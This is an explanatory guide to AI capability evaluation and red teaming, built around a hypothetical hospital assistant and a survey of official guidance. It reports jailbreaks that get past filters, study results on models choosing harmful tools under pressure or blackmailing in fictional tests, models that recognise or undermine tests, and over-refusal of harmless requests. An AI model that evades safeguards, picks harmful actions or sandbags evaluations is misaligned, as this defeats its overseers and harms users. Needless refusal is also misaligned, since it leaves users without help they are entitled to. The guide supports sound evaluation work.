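# Guidance for Organisations on Assessing AI Capabilities and Conducting Red Teaming

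## What are capability assessment and red teaming?

Capability assessment tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a model, or a product that uses one, go wrong. Companies that train AI models do both, usually before a release and often again afterwards. Government institutes and specialist testing firms also do both. Organisations that buy access to someone else's model and build on it do so on a smaller scale.

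A capability assessment produces a measurement, such as the share of a set of programming tasks that a model completed. An organisation needs this kind of result to know how good a model is at chemistry, for example. Red teaming produces a list of failures and the steps that led to each one, which the organisation needs if it wants to know whether a determined employee could get the office assistant to reveal colleagues' salaries. Neither method certifies that a model is safe, because ability and acceptable behaviour are separate matters.

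### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary is easiest to understand through a single example. A hypothetical hospital with 1,200 staff sets up an AI assistant that uses internal documents to answer staff questions, such as how to report a needlestick injury or how much notice a ward needs for annual leave.

The *model* is the trained AI itself. Here it is a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to reply to the text it receives. The hospital did not make the model and pays a technology company for access. The *system* is everything the nurse uses. It includes the model, the standing instructions that the IT department wrote, a search tool that fetches passages from the hospital's documents, a filter, a login page and a chat window. (Engineers call having the model answer from fetched passages retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.) Any of these parts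 can be faulty. If the search tool fetches a superseded policy on insulin, even an excellent model will base its answer on the wrong policy.

The company that trained the model is the *developer*, and the hospital is the *deployer*. The developer knows how it trained the model and can change the model. The hospital knows its own documents and staff, and the harm a wrong answer would do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline on the deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models, divides the work similarly. According to the institute, the developer knows the most about a model's design and baseline abilities, and can reduce risks early for everyone downstream. A deployer may inherit risks from the model, and its own choices of safeguards and setting then raise or lower them.

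A *benchmark* is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that stay the same for every model. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, describes a trial benchmark that the ML Commons group released in April 2024. It has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and a second AI tool judges the answers. The hospital's supplier might quote its model's score on a benchmark of medical exam questions. The hospital would learn almost nothing from that score about whether the assistant can find the right page of the leave policy. To test this, it could write a small benchmark of its own, perhaps 200 real staff questions with answers that the owners of each policy have agreed. The figure of 200 is invented, like every figure about the hospital.

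A *safeguard* is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help or a system from taking harmful actions. At the hospital, one safeguard is a filter that blocks any answer containing a patient's name. Another is an access rule that lets the search tool open only documents the user is allowed to read. The access rule is more reliable because it applies however the model behaves.

If the hospital lets the assistant do more than answer questions, for instance swap shifts in the rota or order gloves, the assistant becomes an *agent*. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent as typically a model plus software that gives it tools, so that it can carry out actions on its own towards a set goal. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than misleading one nurse about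 shifts. A wrong entry in the rota, for example, can leave a ward short of staff.

### Where red teaming came from

The term "red team" comes from the military. In American war games during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet side and had to think like the enemy. Planners later used the same method outside war games, asking a group inside the organisation to argue against a plan so that the people who wrote it heard the objections before an opponent raised them.

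The practice spread to computer security. In the 1970s the US armed forces sent "tiger teams" to break into their own computers. Companies later hired outsiders to try to enter their networks by any route a real intruder might use, such as a stolen password or a plausible phone call to the help desk, and to report how far they got. The success of such a team is fairly easy to measure, for example by whether it reached the payroll database.

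The meaning of "red teaming" loosened when AI developers adopted the term. In the narrowest sense, it means sending prompts to a model to see whether it will produce harmful text or images. Ofcom uses the term this way. In its example, a social media platform is about to add a chatbot that children are likely to use. Testers try to make the chatbot produce pornographic content, and may discover that deliberately misspelt prompts get past its filters. But Ofcom also mentions that the UK's AI Safety Institute was using red teaming more broadly, to test what models can do as well as how well their safeguards hold.

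The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), describes red teaming as a way for developers and providers of AI systems to take an attacker's viewpoint and evaluate their own safeguards against risk. The target is the whole system, which for the hospital would include the search tool and the access rule as well as the model.

The broadest official use of the term "red teaming" is probably American. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to establish guidelines that would enable developers to conduct "AI red-teaming tests". The U.S. AI Safety Institute cites that instruction as part of the basis for its draft guidance on misuse. The draft's seven objectives cover much more than the work of a 1970s tiger team, from identifying risks and protecting the model against theft to monitoring after release and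 public disclosure.

A supplier's statement that it has "red-teamed" a product therefore provides very little information. Ofcom found in 2024 that every major model developer claimed to do some form of red teaming, but that there was no clear consensus on how to do it, what skills it takes or what outcomes it should lead to. The hospital would have to ask whether the testers attacked the bare model or a finished product, what they were trying to make it do, and how long they tried.

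### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

Organisations have tested software for decades, and much of what they have learned applies to AI. A tester gives a program an input and checks the output against the specification. If a payroll program computes a month's overtime correctly today, it will compute the same month correctly tomorrow.

Language models do not give that assurance. A model usually picks each word partly at random from several likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the hospital's assistant gets one question wrong one time in 50. A tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of seeing no wrong answer, and a tester who asks it 20 times still has a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20 is about 0.67). If each of the 1,200 staff then asks the question once, about 24 of them will get a wrong answer.

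The assistant's uses are also open-ended. Unlike a payroll program, which accepts hours and rates, it accepts any typed sentence. The hospital built it for questions about policy, but somebody will soon ask it to interpret a blood result. Developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that others can build a general-purpose model into products its developer never considered, which makes misuse hard to anticipate and measure. The institute also says that a model's performance on one task may be poor evidence of its performance on another, even when the two look related, so testers cannot safely assume that their results apply to tasks they haven't tested.

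Models also have abilities that nobody specified, because developers train them on a great deal of data and find out afterwards what they have learned. More data, more computing power and a larger model often improve performance, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute regards them as imprecise guides to what a given model will be able to do. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) concludes that evaluation has to continue throughout a model's life, because new capabilities and risks can appear during both development and deployment. The hospital faces a small version of this problem whenever its supplier replaces the model underneath the assistant. There is no complete specification to test against, so somebody has to decide what to look for.

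Conventional testing is weakest against people who want the system to fail. A tester might ask the assistant for a colleague's home address, see it refuse, and record a pass. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards as often brittle, because models that developers had trained to decline harmful requests would often comply once an adversary reworded the request or added text to it. Asking a forbidden question only in its plain form is therefore a poor test, and a large part of red teaming is finding the versions that get past the safeguards.

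### The main guidance

Guidance written specifically for this kind of testing is recent. The UK government published *Emerging Processes* in October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit. It offered the document as a menu of nine safety processes for a very small number of frontier companies, and stated that it was not mandatory policy. One of the nine was "Model Evaluations and Red Teaming", which later guidance has tended to treat as two separate topics.

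Much of what followed came from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording follows President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). "SI" in a recent NIST document therefore means what other bodies still call AI, and does not imply superhuman ability.

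Three NIST drafts matter most for testers. The guideline on misuse carries the number AI 800-1. The second, AI 800-2, deals with automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026. AI 200-2 is the subject of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026); it sets out a four-stage method by which an organisation designs an assessment to suit its own system. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

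All three are best treated as drafts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on AI 800-1 until 15 March 2025, and the consultation on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. The centre's list of announcements, as NIST displayed it in early December 2026, contains no final version of either. The comment period for AI 200-2 did not end until 6 October 2026. The newest item on the list is another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027 and covers experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. An organisation can work from a draft, but it should record which version it used.

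The United States also works on testing methods with the nine other members of an international network, among them the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Their first joint guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, whose completion UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced on 23 July. It refers readers in turn to a Starter Kit from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Industry has its own series. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from a body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, beginning with a brief that bears the title *What is Red Teaming?*

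| Issuer and document | Date | Intended reader | Scope | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, *Emerging Processes* | October 2023 | Frontier developers | Nine safety processes, including evaluation and red teaming | Point of reference; now mainly history |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, AI 800-1 | January 2025 (second draft) | Mainly model developers | Deliberate misuse of general-purpose models | Voluntary; no final version listed |
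| NIST, AI 800-2 | January 2026 | Technical staff of developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Automated benchmarks | Voluntary; no final version listed |
| NIST, AI 200-2 | August 2026 | Organisations that assess AI systems | Designing a tailored assessment | Initial draft; comments closed in October |
| J-AISI, red-teaming guide v1.10 | March 2025 (first edition September 2024) | Developers and providers of AI systems | Red teaming | Published guide, open to revision |
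| International Network, best-practice document | July 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Automated evaluation of language models | Published best practice |
| Frontier Model Forum, briefs and reports | 2023 to 2026 | Mainly frontier developers | Capability assessments, third-party assessments, thresholds, red teaming | Industry publications |
| Singapore's IMDA, Starter Kit | In circulation by July 2026 | Teams that test applications | Safety and reliability of applications that use language models | Voluntary |
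| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Includes model evaluation, in its safety and security chapter | Voluntary code linked to the EU's AI Act |

An organisation that relies on only one of these documents will do about half the job. The International Network's text covers automated evaluations, largely of capability, and excludes red teaming, even when it is automated. It also excludes tests of agents, studies of people working with AI, and the interpretation of results. Japan's guide covers little besides red teaming. The Network's narrow scope is reasonable, because its members expect automated evaluations to be among the first that a new testing firm runs, and they recommend combining them with other methods in layers.

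Much of this guidance also addresses frontier developers or professional evaluators, which is a further problem for the hospital. Singapore's Starter Kit is more relevant because it concerns applications. Version 1.10 of the Japanese guide is also more relevant. For that version, J-AISI red teamed a working RAG system, the same type of system as the hospital's assistant, explained each step and wrote up the results as an example set of documents.

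## How does a capability evaluation differ from a safety evaluation?

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best. A safety evaluation measures whether a model or system behaves acceptably, or whether something keeps it from causing harm. Because the second definition covers several things, it is easier to work with four questions: what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its safeguards prevent, and what happens when people use it in a real setting.

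The hospital could ask all four questions about its assistant, and answering one would not answer the others. It could ask whether the model can work out an insulin dose from a chart, whether the model tends to guess when the hospital's documents contain no answer, whether the filter keeps patients' names out of the answers even when somebody tries to get round it, and whether nurses who use the assistant make fewer mistakes than nurses who look things up themselves.

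| Question | Version to test | Conditions | What a positive finding supports | What a negative finding supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The model with safeguards off or reduced | The best prompts, tools and settings available | The model has the ability | This attempt did not bring the ability out; a better one might |
| What does it tend to do? | The model as users will get it | Several courses open, all within its ability | The model does this at about this rate in situations like these | It rarely does this here; other situations may differ |
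| What do the safeguards prevent? | The whole system, safeguards on | Plain requests, then determined attempts to get round the safeguards | The safeguards have a hole | These testers found no hole in the time they had |
| What happens in use? | The finished product, with its users | Realistic work, and a comparison group without the AI | The AI changed this result for people like these | The study detected no change for these people and this task |

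Failing to find something in an evaluation is weak evidence that it is absent, particularly when testing for capabilities. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute lists methods it uses to draw out a model's capabilities, such as better prompts, further training and supporting software, but says it has a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated outsider might achieve.

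Tendency is probably the least familiar of the four, because testers have to control for ability before they can measure it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving each model a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful. The testers told the model that both tools would work and warned it against the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors, and the testers added pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on their measure of how often a model chooses the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the testers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, although the descriptions and warnings stayed the same.

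These were 2025 models working with simulated tools, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Because the safe tool kept failing, the score mostly measures how often a model breaks a rule when it otherwise can't finish its task. This is narrower than a general inclination to do harm, but it would still matter to a hospital that lets an agent edit the rota.

Tendencies also differ from abilities in that more is not always better. An assistant that is too ready to answer will guess at a blood result, and one that is too cautious will refuse a question about annual leave. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper limit on the tendency, and estimates where a model sits on that scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests of four tendencies, including risk aversion and giving opinions beyond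 one's knowledge. Among models of similar ability, differences in these tendencies predictably affected how well the models did their tasks.

### What 70, 28 and 63 measure

Suppose a developer writes 100 proxy questions on hazardous topics. Proxy questions test knowledge close to the dangerous kind without asking for anything dangerous. The developer asks the same model these questions under three sets of conditions. All figures in this example are invented.

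| Version and conditions | Refused | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Safeguards on, plain questions | 60 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Safeguards on, adversarial testing | 10 | 63 | 27 | 70% |

The 70 measures ability, since the model can answer at least that many of these questions. The 28 measures what a user gets by simply asking the finished product, and the 63 measures what a user gets with the testers' tricks. The last column shows that the model's knowledge is the same throughout. The safeguards withhold 42 correct answers from a casual user but only seven from a determined one.

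A manager who sees only the 28 might wrongly conclude that the model needs no safeguards. If the questions were multiple choice with four options, blind guessing would score about 25, so the model would seem to know almost nothing. But the safeguards cause the low score, and anyone who stole the model and removed them would have the model that scores 70. The opposite mistake is to treat the 70 as a measure of what the public can get from the product.

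In practice, filters cause more refusals on some topics than on others, and techniques for getting past refusals can make the answers worse. The share of correct answers among those given will therefore vary, which is a good reason to record refusals and wrong answers separately.

For example, in June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 for everybody. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a question to Fable 5 triggers the safeguards, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes with harmless questions. The system card *Claude Fable 5*, in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests, accordingly reports scores close to those of Mythos 5 where the safeguards aren't triggered and close to those of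 Opus 4.8 where they are. An outsider who tested Fable 5's hacking ability could therefore measure that of Opus 4.8 instead.

A refusal doesn't show whether a model is unable to do a task or merely unwilling, so evaluators can also test a "helpful-only" version, which has reduced safety training. Anthropic did this when it examined whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused, and the helpful-only version fell well below the ability needed.

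A model can also appear safe because it is unable to complete a harmful task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models the paper compared, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that got only 30.4% on a hard science test, had the best AgentHarm score. That score does not show how often the model refused and how often it tried and failed.

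### Two published ways of dividing the field

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates the test behind the 70 from the tests behind the 28 and the 63. It calls the first a *maximal capability evaluation*. Testers look for the upper limit of abilities that could cause harm, through misuse or by accident, to work out what protections the model needs. They usually do this after the developer has trained the model to follow instructions and before anyone adds guardrails. They may use any available tool that fits a specific threat model, including further training. For example, somebody who misuses a paid account has fewer options than somebody who has stolen the model.

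The Forum's *safeguard evaluation* measures the risk after the developer has added safeguards, to guide decisions about release and further protections. Testers repeat it when the safeguards or the mix of training data change, when the model gets more training or a new tool, and when somebody builds the model into a larger system. The hospital built the model into its assistant, so its supplier's earlier safeguard tests do not cover the assistant.

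The Forum says the main tool here is the wording of prompts. That seems too narrow for some products. If customers can retrain the model on their own data, testers should try retraining it too.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides evaluations differently. Its *model safety evaluations* cover only the model's outputs and address the question "is the model capable?" Its *contextual safety evaluations* cover the effects on people and other systems and address the question "is the model useful?", especially to someone with bad intentions. A model may be capable without being useful, for example if it gives a correct laboratory protocol that anyone could have found on the internet. CSET cites a 2024 RAND study of planning for biological attacks, in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than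 access to a language model was.

CSET also explains the limits of proxies. Nobody runs a real biological attack to test a model, so testers measure a proxy, such as whether a person plans faster with the model's help. A good score on questions does not establish that the model would perform well in real use, and people may be unable to carry out a plan that looks good on paper, so none of the three numbers in the invented example measures danger.

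The labels are unreliable because the field has not agreed on what they mean. The Forum counts tests of dangerous capabilities as safety evaluations, so it would call the test that produced the 70 a safety evaluation. CSET does much the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "capability evaluation" so broadly that its aims can include assurance that a system is safe, and excludes only studies of real-world effects. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers generally measure safety as refusal of harmful questions, though recent work has begun to count helpfulness as well. If a supplier tells the hospital that its model "passed its safety evaluations", the model could have refused to answer or not known the answer. The hospital should ask which of the four questions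 the supplier tested, and on which version of the model.

### Hard cases

Some abilities are both useful and dangerous. Finding flaws in software takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, and the Forum cites it as an example where the distinction is unclear. A capability evaluation can measure the skill, but whether the score is good or bad depends on who will use the skill.

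A safety evaluation then measures how the model responds to different requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports on agent tests run without the extra safeguards used in production. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often, so either figure alone would be misleading. Anthropic addresses part of this problem by giving users different levels of access. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos again share one underlying model. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos, while everybody else gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards.

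The distinction is also awkward when a model is incompetent. An assistant that misreads a table of insulin doses can hurt a patient without any attack or harmful intent. The Forum acknowledges in a footnote that the limits of a model's abilities can be a safety risk. In such cases a test of ability is also a test of safety, but the test conditions have to change. A developer worried about weapons wants to know the best the model can do, while a hospital wants to know how often the assistant gets doses wrong on an ordinary night shift, when nurses type hurried questions.

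Honesty is harder to classify. A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model that gives an outdated dose because it learned from an old textbook is wrong but honest. A model that gives a nurse the current dose, but agrees with a consultant who insists on the old one, seems to be saying something it doesn't believe. A quiz on drug doses would catch the outdated knowledge but miss the false agreement, and the score would rise as the model learned more pharmacology. To test honesty, the hospital would need to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with pressure to give a particular answer, and compare the answers.

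### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem across the whole field. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated the weighted combination that best separated the models. This combination, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

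They then reversed the safety scores where necessary, so that higher always meant safer, and checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
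|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get past refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% to −87.5% |

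Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA largely test knowledge, so larger models score better without any safety work. WMDP also tests knowledge, and its correlation is negative only because its scoring treats more knowledge as less safe. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −66.8%. Ren and colleagues describe the correlations for such tests of how models tend to behave as low, which is odd because this one is about as strong as the correlation between two capability tests, though negative.

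The formula used to score an evaluation can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its calibration is no better.

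A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because larger models may really be better at recognising a moral problem. But the developer can't present the higher score as evidence of separate progress on safety. Ren and colleagues asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to publish their correlation with capability, which is a sensible request and requires fairly little work.

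The models in that study are now outdated, with Llama 3 70B among the strongest. Later work has confirmed part of the finding and complicated the rest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour again correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label. The patterns held for models from before and after October 2024.

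Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed about which models were better. For refusal and for bias, the correlations between benchmarks were frequently near zero or negative. This may be because "bias" covers several different things, as they point out, rather than because the tests are bad. Either way, a buyer cannot treat scores from different bias benchmarks as interchangeable.

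Their clearest example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reads carelessly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, and BBQ is often the only bias result developers publish with a new commercial model. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a refusal score should be read alongside a score for needless refusals.

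Wang and colleagues compared AI agents' scores on two knowledge tests with three kinds of behaviour. Higher scores correlated with success at ordinary tasks (+0.60, on a scale from −1 to +1) but had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). More knowledgeable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), but that correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers enlarged the group to 40 models, and the uncertainty around the change is wide. These results are not good evidence that more capable agents behave either better or worse.

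Results for newer models are similar. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's actual circumstances, scores capability and harm avoidance separately. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models, by 0.54 points, but its harm score was barely better than Kimi K2.6's, even though Kimi K2.6 scored 1.06 points lower on capability. When the hospital's supplier announces an upgrade with higher benchmark scores, the hospital still has to repeat its own safety tests.

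### Where red teaming fits

Red teaming is a method that can serve either kind of evaluation. The Forum lists it as a method alongside benchmarks and controlled trials, and treats a test's purpose separately. The AI Security Institute's expert red teamers do both kinds of evaluation. Sometimes they take a scenario, such as a particular crime, and see whether the model helps with each step. At other times they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets.

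CSET classifies red teaming as a contextual evaluation because testers study what an adversary could do with the model. This classification fits a person who spends a week attacking a product, but it fits less well when a program sends thousands of trick prompts to a model outside any product, because that test doesn't examine how people use the model.

The instruction given to the red team determines which kind of evaluation it conducts. For a capability evaluation, the developer in the invented example could give a chemist the model without safeguards and ask how much it helps with a difficult task. For a safeguard evaluation, the developer could give the finished product to someone skilled at jailbreaks and ask them to find a way past the safeguards.

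The two evaluations overlap when an outside tester has access only to the finished product. The AI Security Institute breaks safeguards as one way to find out what a model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the ability. An outside tester who did this in the example would get a score of 63. The tester should report it as "at least 63", because they cannot know that the model scores 70 without safeguards.

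## How does an organisation decide what to test and how deeply?

A score such as "at least 63" is useful only to someone with a decision to make. A developer may have to decide whether to release a model next month, or a hospital whether to open its assistant to every ward. Scoping means deciding, before any test runs, what the test is for and where it stops.

### What to settle before testing

An organisation starts with the decision that the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. If it would release the model whatever the result, the test isn't worth paying for. No test could disprove "the model is safe", so the organisation then turns the decision into a more specific claim that a test could disprove, such as "the assistant never shows a clerk a file that the clerk has no right to read".

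The organisation then needs a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. This determines which parts of the system to test. If the organisation is worried about theft, the testers need the model alone, because thieves would run it without the filters. They need the whole system when the concern is a curious clerk, who can reach the model only through that system.

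Testers should also record the exact version of the model they test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on how large developers test for dangerous capabilities, recommends testing the model that users will get, or a very similar one that has already been through the main fine-tuning. Some developers test earlier snapshots and then use automated measures to check that later changes stay within limits, but the Forum doesn't yet consider this reliable.

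The organisation should then set its thresholds, before it sees any results. Otherwise a team under pressure to launch could see a score of 63 and raise the limit to 65. Some developers preregister the whole plan, including the questions, the scoring and the statistics. The Forum warns that this is sometimes undesirable, because testers often find flaws in the design only once the test is running. A reasonable compromise is to keep the threshold fixed but allow changes to the method, recording each change and the reason for it.

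Time and budget then determine how much of the plan the organisation can carry out. It should list what it left out and why. Otherwise, a manager who reads "no serious findings" will assume that the testers tested everything.

### Building a threat model

Threat modelling came to AI from computer security and national security. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how to do it for cyberattacks, and the method suits other harms with few changes. Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help somebody shut down a region's hospitals with malware. The developer could work through the problem like this:

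1. Choose the outcome to prevent, usually starting with the worst. Past disasters help here, such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. So do expert surveys and workshops.
2. Name the attacker, with their skills, tools and money. A bored teenager and a state intelligence service need different things from a model.
3. Write down the steps of the attack in order. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. Public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK list the techniques that attackers use.
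4. Mark the steps where this attacker would get stuck, and where a model could help.
5. State the assumptions, for example that the hospitals have installed current security updates and that the attacker has a paid account rather than a stolen copy of the model.
6. Match each hard step to a test.
7. Revise the threat model when an incident, a test result or a new attack technique contradicts it.

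An example with invented figures shows why the fourth step matters most. Suppose the attack has four steps, and a novice who reaches a step has an 80% chance of completing it, except for writing the malware, where the chance is 2%. The novice's overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02, or about 1%. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to only 1.3%, while a model that raises the chance of writing the malware to 80% raises it to 41%. The developer should therefore spend most of its testing time on malware, even if the model is also good at writing convincing emails.

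### Three depths of assessment

Testing everything in depth would take too long, so developers usually begin with quicker tests. The Forum describes three common types of assessment, which differ in the resources they require and the strength of the evidence they provide.

| Assessment | What it compares | When it is enough | Time | When to go deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | The new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already assessed | The new model is weaker than one judged safe without safeguards, or similar to one made safe by safeguards that the new model will also have | Days | The new model scores higher and may be near a threshold, or it has a new kind of ability |
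| Bottleneck | Performance on a hard step with that of human experts or another reference | At least one necessary step remains too hard | For a model near a threshold, a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up | The model gets past every bottleneck that the experts identified |
| Threat simulation | Success at a large part of the attack with and without the model | The model adds little to the risk in realistic conditions | No figure given; "extremely resource intensive" | This is the deepest level; the results help to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

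Developers don't always go through these in order. They may run two at once, or run an early experiment with human participants to check whether a supposed bottleneck is real. The Forum's timings may also be out of date, since its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

A relative capability assessment needs benchmarks that correlate closely with general capability, because the aim is to learn from a few quick tests whether the newer model is stronger overall. The same correlation is a fault in a safety benchmark, as discussed in the previous section. The benchmarks must also be hard enough to separate the models. If both score 98%, the results don't show which is stronger. Testers have to prompt both models in the same way and check that the newer one isn't scoring lower because it refuses more questions.

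Even a careful comparison can miss a new kind of ability. A model that can watch a video of laboratory work and correct the user's technique might be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it scores lower on written questions. The Forum leaves such cases to subject experts. Small increases can also add up. If a developer compares each model only with the one before and accepts a rise of three points each time, the fifth model will be 15 points above the last one examined closely. Comparing every model with the same reference model avoids this, and some developers also set a date or a total increase that triggers a fuller assessment.

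A bottleneck assessment depends on experts identifying the right obstacle. For a biological weapon, they might decide that novices lack practical laboratory skills. Testers then measure whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures, often using a version that rarely refuses. If a novice with the model still performs well below a trained specialist, the developer may conclude that the obstacle remains. That conclusion assumes that people well below expert level can't do serious harm, which is plausible for growing a virus but much less so for fraud.

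An organisation may also choose the wrong obstacle to test. For example, a model that fails at inventing new biological threats could still help with an existing one. Two models together can get past an obstacle that stops each of them alone, if one supplies good ideas and the other works out the details. Because outsiders keep improving their prompts and tools after a model is released, the Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or giving the result an expiry date.

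A threat simulation needs fewer guesses about obstacles because participants attempt a long stretch of the attack, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts. To test autonomous risks, the model tries alone, for instance by attacking software in an isolated network. The result is still hard to turn into a statement about the world. One approach is to multiply the number of people who could attempt an attack by the chance that each tries, and then by the increase in their success rate. Suppose 10,000 people could attempt it, one in 1,000 tries each year, and the model raises success from 2% to 6%. That gives 0.4 extra successful attacks a year. If only one in 10,000 tries, it gives 0.04. The experiment measured only the 2% and the 6%, so the answer depends heavily on numbers that came from somewhere else. (All these figures are invented too.)

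Simulations can also overstate or understate the risk. They exaggerate the danger by giving participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. A small study may miss a real effect, and the harmless substitutes may be easier or harder than the real task. Given the cost, the Forum suggests that developers might run such studies periodically to measure the risk from AI in general, rather than for every model. That is sensible if models improve slowly between studies, but if they improve quickly, an earlier model's result is weak evidence about the current one.

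### When to test earlier

Misuse by people with few resources usually requires a widely available model, so a developer can test for it shortly before release. Other dangers are present as soon as the model exists. An autonomous model might take unexpected actions inside the developer's own network, and a deceptive one might undermine the tests. Sophisticated attackers might also steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, during training. The Forum sees these dangers as reasons to assess a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

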